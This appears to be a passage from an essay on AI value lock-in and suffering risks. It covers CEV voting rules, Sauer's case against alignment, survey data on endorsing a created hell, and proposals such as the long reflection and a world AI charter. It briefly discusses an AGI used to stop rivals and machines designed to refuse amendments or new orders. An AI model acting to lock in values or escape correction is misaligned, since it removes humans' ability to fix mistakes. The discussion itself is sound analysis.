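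These two failures need different remedies. Voters who have failed to coordinate need a better procedure, such as a vote on whole packages or advisers who can look ahead, and they will all welcome it. Victims of a tyranny need protection that the tyrants would vote against, so it has to be in place before the tyrants have power. A better procedure might even make a tyranny worse by helping the majority get exactly what it wants.

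Much of the argument about North and South requires only coordination failure, and the examples of the safeguards and the charters show that this can happen within a single electorate that has no rival. These examples are weaker than the race between the two regions, though, because nothing stops the voters from voting again if they notice the mistake before it is locked in.

### Those who have no vote

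Everything so far has concerned people who take part in the decision. Animals, digital minds and people not yet born usually take no part in it, and they could make up nearly all of those who suffer.

CEV would count only the humans alive when the AI starts. Arbital gives several reasons for this. If we would care about other mammals after learning and thinking more, our improved wishes will protect them even if they have no votes. If we wouldn't, giving them votes could make a mistake permanent. Animals whose wishes were improved in the same way might also want very strange things, perhaps including power over other animals. Living people are an obvious group to agree on, and the dead can't object to being left out. Young children and members of isolated tribes count, although they have no power, because it seems unfair to ignore people who will have to live in the future the AI creates.

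That last reason applies at least as strongly to digital minds and future people, who will also have to live there. But giving them votes is difficult in practice. If every digital mind had one, North could win any election by making ten billion copies of a loyal supporter. Future people raise a stranger problem, because the decision affects who will exist. A future with a trillion miserable inhabitants would have more voters than one with a billion happy ones, and it isn't clear which of them should take part in the choice. Guardians could speak for those who can't vote, as they do for children in court, but whoever appointed the guardians could choose bad ones.

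So these minds mostly have to rely on the voters' goodwill. How much goodwill they need depends on the rule. Suppose a share *a* of voters wants to protect digital workers with strength *s*, and each of the others would gain 1 from hurting them. If the AI adds up the strengths, it protects the workers when

$$s > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Suppose votes are weighted by how strongly people care, and 10 per cent of voters want to protect some group from harm. To win, each must care more than nine times as much as one of the others would gain from the harm. Yudkowsky thinks a committed minority could protect animals this way, since most people wouldn't get much out of hurting them once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted. But he also considers that 90 per cent of people might enjoy ruling over artificial slaves so much that even a passionate minority couldn't stop them. Under a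 Condorcet rule, which compares options by majority vote, the 10 per cent would lose however much they cared.

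## Do people want such outcomes? Evidence on cruelty and indifference

If digital minds have to rely on voters' goodwill, how much goodwill voters have matters. The argument so far has mostly assumed that people dislike suffering but fail to prevent it. A simpler alternative is that a terrible future would reflect what people value, in which case better coordination wouldn't prevent it.

The payoff table for North and South can represent both explanations. Voters there take *d* points off their score for each region that uses suffering workers, and the dilemma exists only when *d* is between 0 and 2. If voters instead enjoy the suffering, so that *d* is −1, mutual use is worth 6 to each region and a mutual ban only 4. Any treaty these regions signed would require both to keep the workers.

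Most real voters probably care a little. A mutual ban is worth 2*d* more to each region than mutual use, or 0.2 if *d* is 0.1. Voters won't pursue a treaty if the burden of negotiating and policing it outweighs that gain. They would like the suffering to stop, but not enough to take on that burden, and "indifference" here includes them.

### Sauer's case against alignment

Andrew Sauer gives an especially bleak version of the rival explanation in *The Case Against AI Alignment* (2022), an essay on LessWrong. He expects a misaligned superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and argues that an aligned one would be worse:

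1. Some fates are worse than death.
2. A misaligned AI would kill people because it had no interest in them. An AI with human aims might take an interest in making them suffer.
3. Hatred of outsiders is a basic human value. Almost everyone has somebody they would love to see suffer.
4. Technology would remove the present limits on cruelty. A victim's body eventually gives out, but a torturer could keep an uploaded mind running, prevent it from getting used to the pain, and make copies.
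5. Whoever controls the AI will want some group to suffer, or won't care, or will have an excuse. Value lock-in will then make the suffering permanent.

Sauer concludes that extinction is the least horrible future we can plausibly expect, so he opposes anything that makes alignment more likely.

One objection to the second premise is that a misaligned AI might create suffering workers too. Sauer replies that if suffering is useful, every powerful AI will use it, including an aligned one. He doubts that it is useful, because an AI in full control would rather get rid of any process that had a reason to resist it. But if suffering workers aren't useful, an obedient AI has no practical reason to create them either. That weakens Sauer's own argument, which then depends almost entirely on people wanting others to suffer.

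The third premise seems exaggerated. People who tell an enemy to burn in hell are usually angry, and few of them have ever tortured anyone, though this is partly because of laws and lack of opportunity.

Even if everyone hated somebody, the fifth premise wouldn't follow when many people share control. Imagine a hundred people who each hate one of the others, with no two hating the same person. A proposal to torment any one of them has one supporter and one opponent, the victim, so the other 98 decide. People who hate can get their way if they agree on a target, if one of them rules alone, or if the decision rule gives a hostile minority extra bargaining power, as the parliamentary version of CEV does, but otherwise they need the bystanders to be indifferent.

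### Would reflection remove the hatred?

A common reply to Sauer is that CEV would follow people's improved wishes instead of their present hatreds. Someone who hates a minority because of a false story about crime would presumably stop after learning the truth, and many people already see their dislike of outsiders as a fault.

Sauer doubts that anyone has values independent of social pressure, because the people around us shape what we value. He adds that much cruelty comes from opportunism rather than hatred or fear. Slave owners sexually abused slaves because they could, while the rest of society mostly ignored it. It isn't obvious that knowing more facts would have stopped them.

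*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. CEV is supposed to serve people as they wish they were, but a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt.

The essay imagines a religious dictator who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and then obtains a superintelligent AI. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If the AI went by what he seems to want most, it might change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

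Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to take everyone's wishes into account. But terrorists could steal the technology rather than build it, and dictatorships have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming humbler.

Reflection should therefore help most when hatred depends on a false belief that the person is willing to give up. The essay cites a study of Western societies in which about a fifth of participants leaned against the idea that people should take contrary evidence into account. A large majority accepted it at least in principle, which is a reason to reject Sauer's claim that nearly all humans are the wrong people to control aligned AI. If he is right about the rest, his argument supports keeping aligned AI away from cruel people and limiting what anyone can do with it, but it doesn't establish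 that extinction would be better than trying.

### A survey on creating hell

How many people would endorse endless torture if somebody asked them? The researchers behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them for the analysis. To count as an endorser on their main measure, a person had to give three answers:

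- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it and punish everyone evil there with extreme suffering for ever. Agreement meant at least 5 on a seven-point scale.
- When asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, they chose "Forever", the last of 11 options.
- When asked what share of humanity deserves this, they said at least 1 per cent.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents gave all three answers, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the statement about hell was replaced with one saying that the respondent would build a system of endless pain for deserving people if they could, the figures were 7 to 11 per cent in the first group of countries and 16 to 23 per cent in the second.

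If one per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, suffered for a million years, that would add up to 80 trillion years of suffering. All humans so far have lived perhaps 3 trillion years in total, assuming an average lifespan of 30 years. So fulfilling a minority's wish for such suffering could meet a definition of s-risk based on past human suffering, even if no new minds were created.

### Careless answers

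The analysis left out nearly two-thirds of the original sample. The researchers removed people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or gave an impossible age. The survey had earlier asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and the researchers also removed anyone whose answers to the two questions added up to more than 110 per cent.

In an online discussion of the results, a critic noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal agony. The figure was so high that the critic suspected an error or random clicking. One of the researchers explained that the table included almost everyone, even careless respondents, and that filtering lowered that 58 per cent to 10. The critic replied that if so many of the Chinese answers were careless, those that passed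 the filter were probably less reliable too.

That seems right, but random clicking can't explain the main result. The chance that someone answering at random gives all three answers is roughly

$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{11} \times \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.04$$

Even a sample made up entirely of random clickers would therefore produce only about 4 per cent, so adding them to a sample with a higher rate would lower that rate. People who always chose the most extreme option would be a bigger problem, but the filter would have removed them because they would have said that 100 per cent of humanity deserves happiness and 100 per cent deserves agony. The researchers also say that the proportions hardly changed when they dropped all the attention checks.

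Inconsistent answers are harder to deal with. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of participants passed the filter. Of those, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent gave all three answers. Some people may have liked the idea of hell as a deterrent, or read the question as asking whether they disapproved of evil.

The comparison between countries is weaker still, because none of the samples was representative and they came from two different recruitment websites. The British and American figures for single questions come from one site, and the figures for the other four countries come from the other. In the United States, 39 per cent of respondents from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent from the second. Part of the difference between countries might come from who signs up for online surveys.

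### What people would do with real power

Saying that someone deserves endless pain takes no effort and has no consequences, and people often don't act on what they say in surveys. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 47 per cent of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although the great majority of Americans eat meat.

People can also enjoy the thought of revenge without wanting to carry it out. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists he would never want to act on it. Religion may also restrain people. Most believers who expect sinners to go to hell think only God may send them there, and would consider a man-made hell blasphemous.

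The researchers reply that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as stating it. The airmen who bombed Hiroshima probably couldn't have killed its inhabitants by hand, but they could release a bomb. If someone locked in the future by asking people one question, careless answers would be part of the danger. A less reckless process would let people hear objections and change their minds, though the survey doesn't show how many would.

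The same researchers attribute 69 per cent of the deaths in the worst episodes of mass violence since 1800 to fanatics, and less than 3 per cent to democracies. They acknowledge that they aren't historians and that many of the classifications are debatable. A critic replied that the Mongols killed enormous numbers of people without needing to think them evil, and that large imbalances of power might matter more than ideology.

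Some people who contributed to these deaths may not have wanted them. Some Nazis began with fairly mild prejudice and said more extreme things because it helped their careers and dissent was dangerous, an example of preference falsification. An atrocity can therefore combine a leader's hostile values with his followers' failure to coordinate against him. Democracies account for a small share of the deaths, which is encouraging, but the count excludes animals, and democracies have treated animals much less kindly than people.

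### Factory farming as a test of indifference

Hardly anyone wants hens to suffer, but people want cheap eggs, and keeping hens in cages lowers the price. Factory farming is a better guide to how people might treat digital workers than a survey about hell is, because the suffering is a by-product and the victims can't vote.

Shoppers might buy caged eggs because they don't care about hens, or because one person's shopping makes almost no difference. Suppose that cage-free eggs add $20 a year to a shopper's bill. The shopper would pay $1 to free the few hens that lay those eggs, and $50 to free every hen in the state. That shopper buys caged eggs but votes for a ban. In general, if *k* is the extra cost, *v* is what sparing one's own hens is worth and *V* is what sparing all of them is worth, people buy the product and vote to ban it when

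$$v < k < V$$

If sparing all the hens were worth only $15 to the shopper, *V* would be less than *k*, and they would vote against the ban as well. We can't tell these cases apart from purchases alone, but votes can help.

In California, voting seems to have corrected a coordination failure. In 2008, about 63 per cent of voters approved Proposition 2, which required more room for hens, breeding pigs and calves. Fewer than one in ten American hens lived outside cages at the time. The law at first covered only farms in California, which cheaper producers elsewhere could have undercut. The legislature dealt with that in 2010 by extending the rules to all whole eggs sold in the state from 2015.

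Californians voted for stricter rules on farm animal housing even after the earlier rules had raised egg prices. In *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California*, Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk (2018) estimated that the earlier rules made eggs about 22 per cent more expensive, on average, from December 2014 to September 2016, though the effect shrank to about 9 per cent by the end of that period. Later in 2018, about 63 per cent of voters approved the stricter Proposition 12, which banned cages for hens and required at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig. It applied to eggs, pork and veal sold in California, wherever they were produced.

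The gap between voting and buying appears even when the same people do both, though the actual voters and buyers of caged eggs may still have been mostly different people. In *An experiment on the vote–buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had participants first choose a product and then vote. Many who had chosen one made with caged eggs supported a ban. Some supporters may vote to feel virtuous, since a single vote rarely decides anything, but that is harder to believe of a policy that a state approved twice.

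In September 2022, by contrast, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years by making organic standards the minimum for farm animals. The standards would also have applied to imports, so Swiss farmers would not have had to compete with foreign factory farms. Only one of the 26 cantons, Basel-Stadt, voted in favour.

A majority here rejected a rule that would have bound everyone, which coordination failure can't easily explain. Most voters apparently thought the gain for the animals wasn't worth the higher prices and other costs, although some may have believed the animals were already well off. For voters who believed this, *V* was low because they saw little suffering left to prevent, so the vote doesn't prove that they would accept any amount of it. Switzerland already had strict rules by international standards, including a limit of 18,000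 laying hens per farm, and the government argued that existing law was good enough.

The two results are fairly consistent. In both places, voters seem willing to pay something to reduce suffering, but not very much. Californians banned some of the worst farming methods at a modest price but kept raising and killing animals on a huge scale. The Swiss rejected a much larger change.

### Would people protect digital minds?

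People might treat digital workers worse than hens, since many doubt that a computer can suffer at all. The available surveys are mixed. In 2023, 38 per cent of adults in a nationally representative US survey supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it (Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025).

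A ban on sentient AI would protect digital minds from mistreatment by preventing their creation, but people could support it out of fear for themselves. In the same survey, 63 per cent wanted to ban AI smarter than humans, which suggests that worry about powerful machines was common. People with that motive might stop supporting the ban if sentient AI turned out to be obedient and profitable.

Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola, David Chalmers and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about welfare in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a survey of 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist by 2034 was 30 per cent among the public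 and 25 per cent among researchers.

More people support protecting animals than digital minds, yet animals still live in factory farms. The survey figures don't show what people would give up for a digital mind, because respondents can support a right without giving anything up. They suggest that many people would rather spare digital minds if it required no sacrifice, so *V* is probably above zero for them, but nobody knows whether it is above *k*. North and South would have to give up territory, which is presumably worth more to them than the cheap eggs people get from factory farming.

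Attitudes could change a lot once people live with these systems. A digital worker that talks about its pain might win more sympathy than a hen. But its owner could train it never to mention pain, and then voters might not know that anything was wrong.

### When AI learns present values

Suppose an AI company tries to align a system with what people value, using their behaviour as evidence. From Californians' shopping in 2008, the system would conclude that most of them accepted keeping hens in cages, but from their votes it would conclude that they didn't. Even an AI that learned perfectly from the shopping data could therefore mistake a coordination failure for a value and preserve it.

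jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, make a broader argument about faults in the values themselves. They divide the suffering that AI could cause into three categories: people misusing AI, misaligned AI that nobody controls, and AI that nobody controls but that has flawed human values. They consider the last of these especially neglected. Aligning AI with society's present values, they warn, could mean "amplifying our present moral blind spots and even locking them in". An AI of this kind might expand factory farming, spread wild animal suffering, or copy human lives that contain severe and chronic pain, because the people it learned from never treated preventing such things as a priority.

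This differs slightly from the story of North and South, where the voters still control their AIs and could tell them to stop. Flawed values are more dangerous once people have given them to an AI that won't accept corrections. The voters might regret their indifference a generation later and find that the AI still acts on it.

jonleighton and david-veldran list possible scenarios without saying how probable they are, so their argument is a warning rather than a forecast. There is some evidence of the blind spot, though. An article from the Center for Reducing Suffering reports that work on AI governance systematically leaves out animals' interests. On the rare occasions when animals come up, they usually appear as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem.

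*Position* (2026), a paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, rejects aligning AI with people's combined preferences. It argues that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal loyalty, not for the flourishing of large technological societies. But people's aspirations differ too, and fanatics also have them, so the problem of who decides which ones count remains.

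### Coordination failure, hostile values and indifference

It helps to ask whether a binding rule for everyone, chosen by secret ballot, would have stopped the harm.

| Case | Most likely explanation | Would a binding vote stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| North and South in the original payoff table | Coordination failure | Yes, if one vote covers both regions |
| Caged hens in California | Coordination failure | Yes, voters banned the cages |
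| Factory farming in Switzerland | Indifference, or a belief that existing rules were enough | No, voters rejected the ban |
| People who would create a hell | Hostile values | Yes, as long as they remain a minority and others object |
| Followers who join in an atrocity out of fear | Hostile leaders and a coordination failure among followers | Perhaps, if the leaders allowed the vote |
| Suffering digital workers in a real economy | Unknown, but probably indifference or coordination failure | Only if sparing them costs less than voters will pay |

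The rival explanation is therefore right about some cases, but the evidence for widespread cruelty is weaker than the evidence for widespread indifference. The survey about hell recorded only what people said, and those who endorsed the idea were a minority in every country. Factory farming involves actual choices by billions of people, and it has continued for decades in countries where voters could have ended it.

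Indifference and coordination failure can also occur together. Suppose sparing the digital workers would cost each region 1 point in lost output and treaty expenses. With *d* at 0.4, a mutual ban gains each region only 0.8, so the voters refuse it. If a new method of preventing the suffering lowers the cost to 0.5, the same voters want the ban, and only the coordination problem remains. But if they lock in their decision before anyone finds that method, the workers go on suffering even though the voters would now support a ban.

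## Postponing or limiting lock-in

If the regions in the last example could vote again, the workers would suffer only until someone found the cheaper method. Better treaties, safer voting rules and kinder voters all make a terrible choice less likely, while postponing lock-in shortens the harm if people make one anyway.

If people in a bad equilibrium have a 1 per cent chance of escaping it each year, it lasts 100 years on average. If lock-in holds the same equilibrium in place for a million years, the equilibrium causes 10,000 times as much suffering, even with the same population.

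People can also lose a good arrangement, though. If a bad arrangement has a chance *e* of ending each year, and a good one has a chance *r* of turning bad, then in the long run the share of time that people spend in the bad one is

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With *e* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.1 per cent, that share is about 9 per cent. This is better than locking in a choice with a 30 per cent chance of being terrible, but worse than locking in one with a 1 per cent chance. So the case for waiting depends on people becoming wiser in the meantime, and it doesn't justify leaving everything open for ever.

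### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for postponement is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then reflect, and only then begin to fulfil its potential, perhaps by settling space. He suggests the reflection might take centuries or more. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes MacAskill imagining ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which would be almost nothing in a history of billions of years.

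MacAskill's reason is that people have often been confident and wrong. Aristotle was extremely clever and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery. We probably make mistakes that are just as bad, and our views on how to treat digital minds are an obvious candidate.

Safety has to come first because the wait is so long. Ord puts the existential risk this century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. For a 99 per cent chance, the risk would have to fall to about one in 10,000 per century. That is roughly Ord's figure for natural risks alone, so people would need to eliminate almost all the dangers they have created.

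Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, proposes something similar in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would like a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't see one, so he thinks whoever builds AGI first may have to use it to stop everyone else from destroying the world. They must then resist the temptation to decide what the future should be like themselves, he argues, and pass that question to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He expects that locking in today's morals would be a tragedy, just as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago. He also doesn't want an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on everything.

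Soares is fairly optimistic about the handover because nobody would have to rush once the danger had passed, and because he expects people capable of solving alignment to be unusually willing to give up power. The second reason seems weak, since dictators could steal the technology. Even a well-meaning group couldn't avoid influencing the outcome somewhat. For example, it would have to decide whether to allow digital workers during the wait, and refusing to interfere would also be a decision with very large effects on them.

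### Objections to waiting

Waiting is a coordination problem. Stocker points out that a group might cut the reflection short because it values being the first to explore the galaxy more than making a wiser decision. If others expect this, they have less reason to wait. If 20 groups can send out settlers and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that all of them wait for a century is about one in seven.

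Preventing this would take a strong authority, which Stocker expects to be authoritarian. The reflection was supposed to examine choices such as whether to create a world government, eliminate the risk of nuclear war, or enhance human intelligence so that people can reflect better. But people might need to do these things before the reflection could start.

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) adds that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous expense. Stopping all such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, so that the attempt to postpone lock-in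 would end up causing it.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's article, one defender agrees that the long reflection is rather dystopian but prefers it to destruction by AI, or to economic pressure that changes people's values beyond recognition. They also note that societies changed very little for most of history, so people seem able to live in a static one. This answers the complaint that a static world is unnatural, but it doesn't address the danger that such a world could be permanent.

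Values could also get worse during the wait. Stocker suspects that the philosophers of the reflection would defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle did. If people had reached that stage by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, the philosophers might not admit that those minds mattered. Stocker also doubts that everyone would converge on one answer, because some good ways of life exclude others. People might then still have to settle the question by a vote or a bargain, after waiting 10,000 years.

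Delay also has a downside. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses the potential for at least $10^{14}$ human lives. However, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The argument for haste is even weaker for people who think we have no duty to create happy lives.

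Delay would do more harm to those already alive. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supports slowing AI down but recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Animals in factory farms would also go on suffering while philosophers debated their treatment.

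The reflection might not need to be long. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about $10^{36}$ computations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform $10^{42}$ a second. Such a computer could repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build it, and they could make their worst mistakes while doing so. It is also unclear whether moral questions need more computation or something else, such as more experience of living with digital minds.

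These objections seem strong enough to rule out stopping the whole world for thousands of years. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider an especially important choice. Most of his criticism does not apply to this much smaller proposal.

### A world AI charter

Suppose the world votes, by 55 per cent to 45, for a charter that governs AI and the settlement of space. It permits digital workers, because most voters believe these workers can't suffer. Thirty years later, researchers show the workers are in agony, and 60 per cent of voters want to free them. If the charter is enforced by machines designed to reject amendments, no one will be able to free the workers.

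Expiry dates would help. Suppose each clause lapses after 20 years unless voters renew it by secret ballot. They renew the permission in year 20, learn the truth in year 30 and let it lapse in year 40. The workers suffer ten years longer than if voters could change the charter as soon as they learned the truth, but not for ever. This works only if a lapsed permission becomes a ban, because with no rule at all North and South would return to their race.

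Good rules would expire too. If voters renew a good rule 95 per cent of the time, it has less than an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 votes over a thousand years. An expiry date also would not affect settlers who have already travelled too far to hear of it.

The charter could keep those settlers within reach by requiring two-thirds of voters to approve any irreversible act, such as sending settlers beyond recall or building machines that refuse new orders. If only 55 per cent vote to send the settlers beyond recall, the settlers stay close enough to call back, and the workers can still go free in year 30. The two-thirds rule must not apply to ordinary amendments, because then the 60 per cent who want to free the workers would lose.

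Voters would have to know which acts are irreversible. Hanson's small choices would never come to a vote, because none of them looks permanent by itself. A minority of just over a third could also block settlement for ever. One compromise is a threshold that starts at 90 per cent and falls to a simple majority over a century. This gives people time to discover mistakes without giving any minority a permanent veto. It would not protect the workers, though, if 95 per cent of voters were wrong about them at the start.

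The charter could also limit unbreakable commitments. In the original payoff table, a region that abandons a mutual ban alone gains a point, so a treaty that either side can leave is almost worthless. But the regions could have their treaty machines stand down only when both governments ask. Neither region could then cheat, and together they could end a treaty they both regretted. In the charter example, both governments could stop supplying workers in year 30, even if they had signed a treaty to supply them.

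Letting the parties cancel a treaty doesn't protect its victims. Two governments that were content with the suffering their treaty caused would never cancel it, and they could cancel a treaty that banned such an arrangement. Threats are also harder to regulate than treaties, because a region can commit itself to a threat in secret. Surrogate goals might reduce the damage if a threat were made despite regulation.

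### A permanent ban on extreme suffering

All these measures leave a majority free to torment others for as long as it likes. The charter could therefore permanently ban putting any mind into extreme suffering and leave everything else open to change.

This ban would lock in present values, which Soares warns against, but it is easier to justify than most lock-ins. Moral views differ less about extreme suffering than about what makes a future good. The ban would also protect minds that have no vote, as a constitutional right would. It would take little freedom from later generations, who could still choose their own religion, government and way of life.

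Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how bad torment is. If a tormented life is 100 times as bad as a flourishing one is good, removing a 1 per cent risk of the civilisation with the tormented minority is worth only about 0.1 per cent of the future's value, so the ban is worthwhile only if we lose less than that by enforcing it and giving up what it forbids. If a tormented life is 10,000 times as bad, people should be willing to give up about 10 per cent of the future's value to remove the same risk.

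The ban could also leave digital workers unprotected forever. The voters who adopt the charter think that these workers can't suffer, so they might write a ban that covers only creatures with nerves. A ban that covers anything able to suffer avoids this mistake, but somebody has to interpret it, and a corrupt interpreter could declare that the workers feel nothing.

It also matters whether the machines have a rule to follow or a goal to achieve. Every life carries some risk of extreme suffering, so an AI with the goal of minimising extreme suffering might decide to prevent all births or to kill everyone painlessly. A rule against causing extreme suffering gives it no reason to do either. The rule needs an exception for consent, since people willingly go through childbirth and gruelling races, but a company could exploit that exception by designing workers that consent to anything.

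Enforcement may be the most serious problem. A suffering mind could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, so inspectors would need access to all of them. A dictator who seized that inspection system could keep using it for surveillance after dropping the ban. If everyone knew that the enforcers would give up anything to prevent suffering, threatening to cause it would be a very effective way to extort them.

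A safer version would be easy to strengthen and hard to weaken. A simple majority could extend protection to a new kind of mind, but removing it would take 90 per cent. Voters would probably sometimes protect machines that feel nothing, and would then find it hard to reverse the decision. That risk seems worth accepting, because failing to protect minds that can suffer could leave vast numbers of them in agony. But this version would not be strictly permanent, so it would not stop a society in which nearly everyone had turned cruel.

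### Concentrated or dispersed power

All of these rules need an enforcer. A single world authority could enforce them and also end the race between North and South, but if that authority made one bad choice, the whole world would have to live with the result.

Suppose one government controls all settled space and has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a terrible future. If ten governments instead divide that space equally and choose independently, each with the same chance of choosing badly, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. On average, a tenth of the territory is terrible in both cases. Because a tenth of settled space could easily contain astronomical suffering, dividing power makes some s-risk more likely but the worst ones much less likely.

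The average changes if the governments affect one another. Races and threats might raise each government's chance of choosing badly to 30 per cent, which would make dispersal worse. But if ruthless people are the most likely to win sole power, a single government's chance might be 40 per cent. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Dispersed power also lets a region that cares a great deal about suffering pay its neighbours to prevent it, whereas that region might be outvoted in a single world vote.

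A possible compromise is a central authority that enforces the ban on extreme suffering, stops irreversible launches and controls weapons that could kill everyone, while regions decide the rest. But an authority strong enough to stop North is also strong enough to rule it, so its most drastic acts could require approval from several independent bodies. If three bodies would each wrongly approve a terrible act 10 per cent of the time, all three would do so only once in a thousand. But if each also wrongly refused 10 per cent of good acts, together they would block about 27 per cent of them. The protection disappears if all three rely on the same AI for advice, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

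### Coordination in late 2026

The coordination efforts of 2026 aim more narrowly to slow AI development enough to keep it safe. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the same problem that North and South face. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A public letter is a sensible way to do this, because people who privately want to slow down may not know how many others agree, but it does not commit anyone to act.

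In September, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was the first. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named competition, the desire for profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to slowing down.

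At the end of that month, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met officials in December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the accord remains voluntary.

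The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the day they met, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported.

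On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for 60 to 90 days no one could use a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work, and regulators could block dangerous training or releases. Anthropic has delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

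Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to burden smaller rivals with rules that only large companies can afford. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

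None of these efforts legally binds anyone, and none was designed to prevent value lock-in. Human control of AI is a good principle, but it would not prevent lock-in in North and South, where voters fully control their AIs until they choose something irreversible. A 90-day delay could give time to catch a dangerous model, but a society would need far longer to decide how to treat digital minds.

Some of this work could be useful later. Evaluators with inside access are an early version of the inspectors a treaty on digital workers would need, and the incident channel at least gets rival governments used to telling each other about failures. However, Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first. His plan would slow the race between companies while democracies kept trying to win the race between countries. It also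 sets no limit on what the winner could make permanent.
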